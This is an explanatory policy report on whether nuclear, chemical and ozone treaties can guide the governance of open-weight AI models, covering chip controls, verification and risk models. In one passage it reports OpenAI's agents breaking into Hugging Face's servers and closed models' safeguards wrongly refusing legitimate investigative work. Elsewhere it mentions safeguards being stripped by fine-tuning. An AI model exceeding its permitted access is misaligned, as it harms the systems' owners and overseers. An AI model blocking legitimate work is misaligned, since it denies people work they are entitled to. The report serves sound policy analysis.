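# Open-Weight AI Models and Treaty Precedents: Does Free Copying and Modification Make Arms-Control and Environmental Agreements a Poor Guide?

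## What open-weight models are and why treaty precedents are in question

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish models this way, and the American companies Meta, Google and OpenAI do so for some of theirs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface.

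Several prominent people in AI have proposed international rules based partly on the nuclear treaties, and others cite the agreements on chemical weapons and the ozone layer as precedents. Critics object that those agreements covered physical things, while a published model is a file that can be copied for free. They add that it may run on an ordinary computer and that anyone who has it can modify it. Defenders of the comparison reply that building the strongest models and running them at large scale still depends on scarce chips and a handful of companies, both of which states can regulate.

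### How a model becomes a file

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, describes how these weights are set. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a small set of examples to change what it does, such as teaching it to read radiological images. At this stage developers also add safeguards, which are further training or filters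 around the model meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training leaves the developer with a file of weights. Running the model to get outputs, called inference, requires that file, a fairly short program that describes the network's layout, and a computer with enough memory. The training data and training chips are no longer needed.

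Both stages use compute, the processing that chips do to train or run a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training uses an enormous amount once, while inference uses a small amount each time someone asks a question. A company with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs a great many chips, but one person asking one question at a time needs few. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute per question because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. The publisher of an open-weight model has already paid for the training, so a stranger who downloads it pays only for inference.

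### What a person can do with the file

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the file without giving up the original. They can also shrink it by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory, but makes it somewhat less accurate. A model with N weights at b bits each takes up N × b / 8 bytes. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). It would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, far more than any home computer holds in working memory. A model with 20 billion weights, about the size of the smaller of the two that OpenAI published in August 2025, shrinks from 40 gigabytes to 10, which fits in a good laptop's memory.

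Once the model fits on a home machine or rented servers, the holder can run it with no connection to the company that made it. The holder can also fine-tune it with a tiny fraction of the original training effort, because the weights already contain most of what the model needs and the new examples only adjust them slightly. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can Open-Weight Models Ever Be Safe?* that the purpose can be anything from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack. The holder can then publish the altered version. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) in *Beyond the Binary*.

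Most of these models are not open source in the usual sense, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that places few limits on use. Most AI companies that publish weights withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, and some attach restrictive licences. Withholding the data and code does little to prevent misuse, because running or altering a model requires only the weights. Licences have not helped much either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence forbade.

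### What the publisher gives up

A person who uses a closed model sends every request to computers that the developer or its partners control. The developer can log the request, filter it, refuse it or close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently found some users had used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons, and that it banned and reported the accounts. With an open-weight model there is no account to ban, and in the same article Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared such a model to a helper that "you just get to take home".

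OpenAI made the same point to the US government. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quotes the company's account of how it and Microsoft disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said this would have been impossible had the weights been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. But NTIA also inferred that keeping weights private does not keep adversaries out, since these hackers had picked closed models, though it does give the developer a chance to notice them.

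Closed models can also be altered. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models through its interface, on its own servers and with rules about what the training examples may contain, according to an article in Lawfare. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used such a service to strip a closed model's safeguards, and concludes that the same attack is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. A company that discovers the attack on its closed model can quickly shut down the service or change its rules.

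Nobody can do that for a file already on other people's disks. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a listing, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual abusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy elsewhere. The operator of a closed model can also correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open one can only release a new version and hope that people switch. A closed model would be in the same position if its weights were stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, though they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

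The features that make open weights hard to police are also the reason people want them. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can adapt one to a language that no large company serves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. Anyone negotiating an agreement to restrict open weights would have to weigh the loss of these uses against the harm it prevented.

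### Why people look to the treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, promised them civilian nuclear technology in return, and relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned all chemical weapons and required members to destroy their stocks. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. All three came after the technology had spread to several countries or to whole industries, which is why people cite them as grounds for hope about AI.

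The nuclear case dominates the discussion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI, according to Minval Politika's account of a *Foreign Affairs* essay (2026). The same account describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could hold powerful computing chips. The proposal treats chips as the counterpart of uranium and does not cover model weights.

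### The objection in three claims

*Copying is free.* AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues largely from the fact that technical knowledge can be copied indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places. It adds that companies profit by making their models widely available. Free copying makes it hard for the parties to a treaty to verify that the others are complying. An inspector can weigh uranium and compare it with the books, but no ledger could record how many copies of a file exist. NTIA points out that a country that banned open weights while others allowed them would have to block foreign websites to enforce the ban. An article in Tech Policy Press, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face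 or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which American law can reach. It concedes that offshore facilities and customers are a gap.

Only small open-weight models are cheap to run today. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware. Kimi K3 clearly needs specialised hardware, even after quantisation. How much the low cost of running small models matters depends on how dangerous they can become.

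*Anyone can modify an open-weight model.* If anyone can remove safeguards, a treaty requiring developers to install them would work only until someone took them out. Özcan and colleagues say that fine-tuning can do this with minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident. Experiments are needed to determine whether developers can build protections that survive fine-tuning, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

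The objection is strongest when all three claims hold for the same model. People worry about a model that is small, dangerous and already public. If a dangerous model can run only in a large data centre, the authorities can inspect that building, and a model that runs on any laptop hardly needs a treaty if nobody can use it to cause serious harm.

### The reply in three parts

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Whoever controls that training influences which weights are created.

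The chips used to train AI models are scarce physical objects, and a large share of them is in the United States. Hedlin cites an estimate that the country hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity.

*Large-scale deployment is concentrated.* One person can run a small model at home, but serving millions of people or running thousands of copies of a strong model at once requires data centres.

Each of these is a candidate control point, a step that few actors can perform and that an authority can watch or block. These control points are consistent with the claims that copying is free and that anyone can modify a published model. Someone could accept the whole objection for models already released and still hold that states can decide what gets released next by controlling training and chips.

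The reply also has weaknesses. AI development already spans tens of firms and countries, unlike the making of nuclear weapons, according to a 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The AI Frontiers essay argues that better algorithms and model designs keep improving performance, so expensive chips may not constrain the most advanced models permanently. Developers can also pass some of a costly model's ability to a cheaper one through distillation, which means training the cheaper model on the stronger one's outputs. And the lead that comes from concentration may be short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests.

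### Three things "defeats the precedents" could mean

People who argue that open-weight models make arms-control and environmental treaties a poor guide may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most sweeping claim is that no treaty on AI is possible. This would follow only if every step in making and using AI were as hard to control as copying a file, so one workable control point would refute it. A more serious argument for it is that treaties bind governments, but a file can reach people who answer to none. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Lopez Conte (2026) finds that policy has not kept pace with the spread of these models among malicious non-state groups. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*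 (2025) announced a project to evaluate whether existing non-proliferation and arms-control frameworks could help, so the institute evidently regards the matter as open.

A narrower claim is that a treaty could not control weights but could control other steps. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that developers lose control once they publish, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Whether a treaty on weights is possible depends on what it covers. Nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, but an identifiable company decides to publish on a particular day, and a government can attach conditions to that decision. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) goes further and calls open-weight models an unusually promising subject for an agreement.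 Because the weights are public, researchers in either country can test whether a model meets a shared standard without having to trust the other side. Tests done after release come too late to withdraw a model that fails, so the standard would also need testing before publication.

The third possibility is that a treaty restricting training or chips could delay dangerous open models but never prevent them. Nuclear controls did not fully prevent the spread of weapons either. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India and Israel did acquire it, and South Africa built six warheads before dismantling them. The other four never did. Minval Politika's account stresses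 that determined states such as Pakistan and North Korea got their weapons anyway, and that American pressure and the cost of a weapons programme often did more than the treaty to restrain the rest. If even the most admired precedent mainly slowed and limited the spread, the fact that a treaty could only delay open models does not by itself set AI apart. The length of the delay may, since nuclear controls slowed the spread by decades and open models are now only months behind closed ones.

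## Theories of what makes a technology governable by treaty

Writers who reject the nuclear treaties as a model for AI propose different replacements but give similar reasons why the treaties worked, starting with the scarcity of nuclear materials. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) add that these materials have unique, measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect secret work from tiny traces. They regard AI as essentially software, expect inspections like the IAEA's to fail on it, and think the growth of open-source AI makes it even harder to contain.

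Afina and Lewis acknowledge that training can require supercomputers, but they give this little weight because developers increasingly design the finished applications for mass use. However, a widely used product can still be made in only a few places. Cars are an example, and governments regulate much of their safety at the factory.

### What the critics concede about chips

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that a bomb and a large language model both need scarce physical inputs, nuclear fuel for the bomb and advanced chips for the model. But they argue that a treaty can separate peaceful from harmful work much more easily for nuclear technology than for AI. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can allow the power station and forbid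 those steps. AI work can't be divided this way, since a model that helps chemists design a medicine might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Foreign governments are also likely to notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments might control who builds cutting-edge models, but could do very little to contain one after an open release.

Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend agreements on what states do with AI. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither could stop the other from having the tools to do so. The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. Such pledges bind only governments, not a criminal group that has downloaded a model. Klyman and Piliero partly address this by pointing to the Outer Space Treaty,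 which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would cover a company that publishes a dangerous model but not the people who download it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in their AI Frontiers essay, doubt that states can control even the chips. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that others can't get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. On this view, export controls delay access to chips, and governments have to decide how to use that time.

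Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because even the oldest bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. If the value of AI is continuous, a delay of a year or two benefits whoever is ahead. But some harms may have a threshold. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would, like an old bomb, stay dangerous long after better models had replaced it.

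Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that model weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges. Export controls work reasonably well on objects that officials can trace, he says, but the attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code. Yet Gomes favours a multilateral body that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear energy. It would rely on security hardware in new chips that would log large training runs and report regularly to an authority. Older chips would lack this hardware, and Gomes cites the Montreal Protocol as an environmental precedent for handling them, because it allowed years of transition while new production met stricter standards. The same approach would work for chips only if the new ones soon made up most of the world's computing power.

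In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), Eoin McNamara of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs doubts that a stigma like the one on nuclear weapons could contain AI by itself, because many AI technologies are easy to replicate once someone has paid to invent them. But he thinks governments can track the chips used for training much as they track weapons-grade uranium.

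None of these writers claims that every AI treaty must fail. They disagree mainly about whether chips can do the job that uranium did.

### Why chips might do the job

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the most detailed argument that they can. One of the lead authors is Haydn Belfield, who also proposed the chip treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

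- Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that consumes a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, which means that a supplier can physically keep a chip from someone.
- It is quantifiable, because an authority can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because very few companies can design the chips, manufacture them or build the manufacturing machines.

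Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. They rated algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and data low on detectability and concentration. They rated trained models, which are what a publisher releases, low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability and high on concentration. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. They also apply to trained models in general, and a published model would surely rate lower than medium on excludability.

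The main advocates of governing chips therefore agree with the critics about weights, and their argument starts from that point. Sastry and colleagues conclude that, because regulators cannot find every copy of a model, rules on how people use models cannot by themselves prevent the most severe harms, and governments must also regulate development.

They acknowledge that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially when people can readily get the weights, though it could still identify the actors with the largest capacity for inference. They also warn that better algorithms and hardware may erode the controls, and that some narrow models may be dangerous without needing much compute. Satellites can help find large data centres, but most of these hold ordinary computers rather than AI chips, so a picture of a building is weak evidence of what happens inside.

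Smuggling is the most concrete evidence against the excludability of chips. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case proves that export controls can be evaded, but also that investigators can sometimes follow chips from seller to buyer, which they cannot do with copies of a file. Chips are less excludable than enriched uranium and much more excludable than weights, so a treaty would have to work with partial excludability.

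### Whether states would let each other look

An authority may be able to detect and count chips without being allowed to inspect them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a general theory of when states accept inspection. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, and they argue that two features determine how much trouble this causes.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions follow the same development path, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

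Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors checking one thing learn about many others, and governments fear for their military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They split some by period, which gave 29 cases. The table shows typical results.

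| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 set limits without inspections |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

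A technology can become easier to govern by treaty over time, as missiles did. In 1964 a proposed freeze on missiles collapsed, largely because the United States wanted to inspect Soviet launch sites that served both space rockets and weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites. American analysts could tell the two apart from a distance, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments reached an agreement.

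As satellites became more versatile, their peaceful and military uses became harder to tell apart, since any spacecraft able to repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems. Vaynman and Volpe place such technologies, which have many uses that are hard to tell apart, in a "dead zone".

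Open model weights look like an extreme case of dual-use technology. The same file can serve a hospital or an army, and switching between them may take no more than a new instruction. Free copying also encourages people to use the file everywhere. A treaty that allowed civilian use of published models but banned military use would be hopeless to verify.

The theory also counts against proposals to control chips. Vaynman and Volpe left microprocessors out of their cases because they are components rather than weapons. They expected most of the technologies they left out to fall in the dead zone and noted that no international agreements limited them, though they thought states had also had little to gain from such limits. A data centre could train a customer-service model one day and a military one the next, and an inspector inside it could learn a great deal about the company and the state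 that use it.

Two changes in treaty design could ease the problem. An agreement could limit the size of any training run, whatever its purpose, so that inspectors would only have to measure compute, not decide whether the work is military. However, this would also restrict harmless civilian projects. The parties could also limit what inspectors learn. Gomes describes proposed chip hardware that would confirm that a run used less than a set amount of compute without revealing the model or the data. He says that proving such things at scale remains a research problem.

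Publication is much easier to check. Nobody can secretly publish a model to the whole world, and inspecting a published file reveals no secrets because the file is already public. A promise not to publish certain weights would therefore avoid much of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. But a single violation might be enough to spoil the agreement.

### When one publisher is enough

The economist Scott Barrett studied how the number of countries that must cooperate affects the prospects for an agreement. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) sorts global public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from, by whose effort determines the result. His talk, Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), used examples including asteroids, climate change and polio.

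One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, so asteroid defence is a single-best-effort problem. Climate change depends on the combined emissions of all countries, so Barrett would call it an aggregate-effort problem. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, published under the same title, points out that small states such as Monaco could stay out of a climate agreement without much effect. Polio is a weakest-link problem, because a country that fails to eliminate the virus can reinfect the others. Withholding a dangerous model is an act of restraint, which Barrett treats in a separate chapter, but the question of whose behaviour decides the outcome matters just as much there.

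Weights create a weakest-link problem whenever a single public copy is enough to cause the harm. Suppose that n developers each have a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model and that their decisions are independent. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 14% for three developers and 64% for 20. To bring the risk with 20 developers down to 14%, each would have to reduce its chance from 5% to about 0.8%.

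If the 5% is a yearly chance, the first publication comes after about seven years on average with three developers and about a year and a half with 20. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many companies can train a frontier model.

Partial compliance can still help. If 15 of the 20 developers joined a treaty and never published, the risk from the other five would be 23%, down from 64%. But if one of the five was certain to publish, the restraint of the other 19 would at most delay publication. Winning over the developer most eager to publish would therefore reduce the risk more than signing up ten cautious ones.

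The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on how far one breach spreads the technology. A country that breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty gets a bomb only for itself, while a developer that publishes dangerous weights gives them to everyone. The ozone agreement had less of this problem because the damage grew with total emissions, so a country outside it added only its own share.

Many AI harms also grow with total use, including mass-produced fraud, floods of propaganda and the electricity consumption of data centres. If 20 companies accounted equally for AI-written fraud and 15 of them stopped it, fraud would fall by three quarters, provided the fraudsters did not move to the other five. Control over data centres also helps more against these harms than against misuse of a single copy. The weakest-link calculation fits best where one skilled use of one copy could kill many people,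 as with biological weapons. Cyberattacks fall between these cases, since one intrusion can do great damage but the total depends on how many attackers there are and how quickly defenders repair their systems. A developer that built a tool to find and fix software flaws could help everyone, like the country that deflects the asteroid, but only if software owners installed the repairs.

Developers' decisions may not be independent, as the formula assumes. Developers in one country follow the same government, and an accident might frighten all of them at once. If all 20 always made the same decision, the chance that at least one published would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. If each developer's chance stays at 5%, this kind of correlation makes a first release less likely, but many developers would publish together when it happened. Rivalry may also raise the 5% itself, for example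 if companies publish to win users from a competitor. And if no two developers ever both published, the chance that one of the 20 did would reach 100%. The formula shows why the number of developers matters, but 64% is not a forecast.

### Whom withholding delays

The calculation above counts every publication as a loss, but publishing a model also gives it to people who defend against attacks, and some attackers may already have something as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) weighs these effects mathematically. It compares four choices for a laboratory that already has a model with both helpful and harmful uses: keeping it under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions.

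Commey assumes that safeguards on a published model often deter casual misusers, but that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each find a substitute after a random time. They might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or download a foreign model. Each group succeeds at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In his baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of about 1.43 years. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

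Withholding a model gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when adversaries obtain substitutes at a higher rate. Immediate publication adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's capability after t years, where q is how useful the model is to that group, λ is the rate at which the group obtains substitutes, and e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have had no substitute. At the baseline rates, that chance after one year is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders, so publication adds more for defenders if the model is equally useful to both. It adds more for adversaries if the model is much more useful for attack. Casual misusers have few other routes to the capability, so they gain nearly the full benefit of publication.

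For that reason Commey does not conclude that laboratories should publish. Under the baseline assumptions, the best choice is to give selected defenders the model about 1.7 years before publishing it, followed closely by publishing at once with safeguards, and then by controlled access. The head start helps only if defenders put protections in place before adversaries get a substitute, which happens about 72% of the time at baseline. With slow defenders (a rate of 0.5) and fast adversaries (a rate of 4), a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

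He then varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the option of giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, and when he narrowed them it fell to 7.7%. The results also depended heavily on the seriousness of casual misuse. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of that range and 38.2% in the highest quarter.

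Commey lists important omissions from the model. It includes no events that give adversaries and defenders a substitute at the same moment, as the release of a strong foreign open-weight model would. In the model, a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, and selected defenders never leak their copies. No one has measured how long real adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes, so we cannot yet tell whether withholding delays adversaries or defenders more.

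The more serious limitation for a treaty is that the model covers one laboratory's decision and takes the rates as given. An agreement among the main developers would aim to lower those rates by stopping foreign releases. The rates for separate routes add up, so one can estimate the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign open-weight releases add 0.6 per year to each group's rate. Without them, sophisticated adversaries would wait 2.9 years on average and defenders ten years. Everyone would wait longer, but defenders would fall much further behind because they are less able to steal or distil a model. A treaty that stopped publication would therefore need to give defenders some supervised access, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb.

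## What the nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties controlled

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol each focus on physical substances at some stage of production, where governments or inspectors can count them, rather than trying to control a technology as a whole.

### Nuclear: the material rather than the design

Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by July 1968, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature. The treaty's text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, limits the term "nuclear-weapon State" to countries that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so no other country can join as one. Many other countries could have built nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards. Many were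 building or planning plants that could make its fuel, partly because the United States was exporting civilian nuclear technology.

The design of the bomb had not stayed secret. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a weapon by mid-1953, but the Soviets, who had spies in the American programme, tested one within months. In the mid-1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and judged the result workable. Libya later obtained weapon drawings from the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had not enriched enough uranium for a single bomb.

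Libya lacked the material for a bomb. That material is either plutonium, which must be made in a reactor and separated from the spent fuel, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share usually takes thousands of centrifuges.

The treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help anyone else build a bomb, including by sharing designs, but its inspectors check only nuclear material. Under Article III, every other member must accept IAEA safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities. No member may export such material, or equipment made specially to process it, to a country without the bomb unless IAEA safeguards will apply there. The treaty did not list this equipment, so a group of exporting countries began meeting in 1971 to write a list, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.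 After India's 1974 nuclear test, the exporters formed a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines also cover dual-use equipment, software and technical information. These guidelines are voluntary, and the IAEA takes no part in them.

#### How the accounting works

The IAEA measures its task in significant quantities, each the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Its glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). At 90% enrichment, that 25 kg comes in about 28 kg of metal, which would fill a 1.5-litre bottle. For uranium below 20%, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium.

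IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that each state must keep its own system of accounts for this material. Inspectors then count the fuel rods and containers, measure their contents and compare the results with the declared figures, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. The sum for a plant is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

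A plant that starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg should have 320 kg left. If inspectors measure 318 kg, they must judge whether the 2 kg difference is measurement error or theft. This is harder at larger plants. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA also relies on seals and cameras. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

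The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The glossary gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has all the necessary factories and has already built and tested the weapon's other components. The agency therefore plans for a state that lacks only the material. Nuclear controls have long assumed that knowledge would spread, which weakens the argument that AI is different because its methods are public. But a file of weights can be copied as easily as a blueprint and is also the finished product, so someone who has the file needs no scarce material to use it.

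Critics consider the official quantities too high. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, proposes cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. He says adopting the lower figure would roughly double the number of inspections needed, and the agency is short of money. The IAEA (2026) also aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, yet it estimates that a state could turn uranium metal into bomb parts in under two weeks.

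#### What the treaty leaves alone

IAEA safeguards do not apply to uranium mines or ore, and a state may withdraw material from inspection to fuel naval reactors after making an arrangement with the agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate towards disarmament. Article IV encourages members to exchange scientific information for peaceful uses. A member can legally enrich uranium, come close to having a weapon, and then leave the treaty with three months' notice.

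Checking declared material also doesn't reveal plants that a state never declares. According to Asterisk, the agency discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 144 states with such a protocol in force and 47 that had a basic agreement but no protocol.

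Even good accounts go out of date when inspectors lose access. Iran has kept them out of its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in November 2026 the agency still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency knows the amount from earlier inspections. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* gives the enrichment as 60%, so the stock holds about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months.

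Scarce material only partly explains why so few countries built the bomb. Asterisk argues that most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against it. The United States promised to protect allies that gave up the idea, the Soviet Union restrained its own allies, and regional treaties allowed neighbours to reassure each other. These arrangements worked because most states wanted security and could get it without the bomb. Companies and governments want strong AI models for many reasons, and a military alliance would satisfy few of them.

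### Chemical: the purpose and the quantity

Chemical weapons were far easier to make than nuclear ones and had spread more widely. Armies used chlorine, phosgene and mustard agent in the First World War, German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and Iraq used mustard and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. By 1993, when the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, the United States and Russia each held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also had ordinary industrial uses, so banning them would have shut down much of the chemical industry.

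The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical or a precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. It covers chemicals invented after 1993. It also covers chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's lists because water companies and factories use so much of it. A cylinder of chlorine held legally at a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb.

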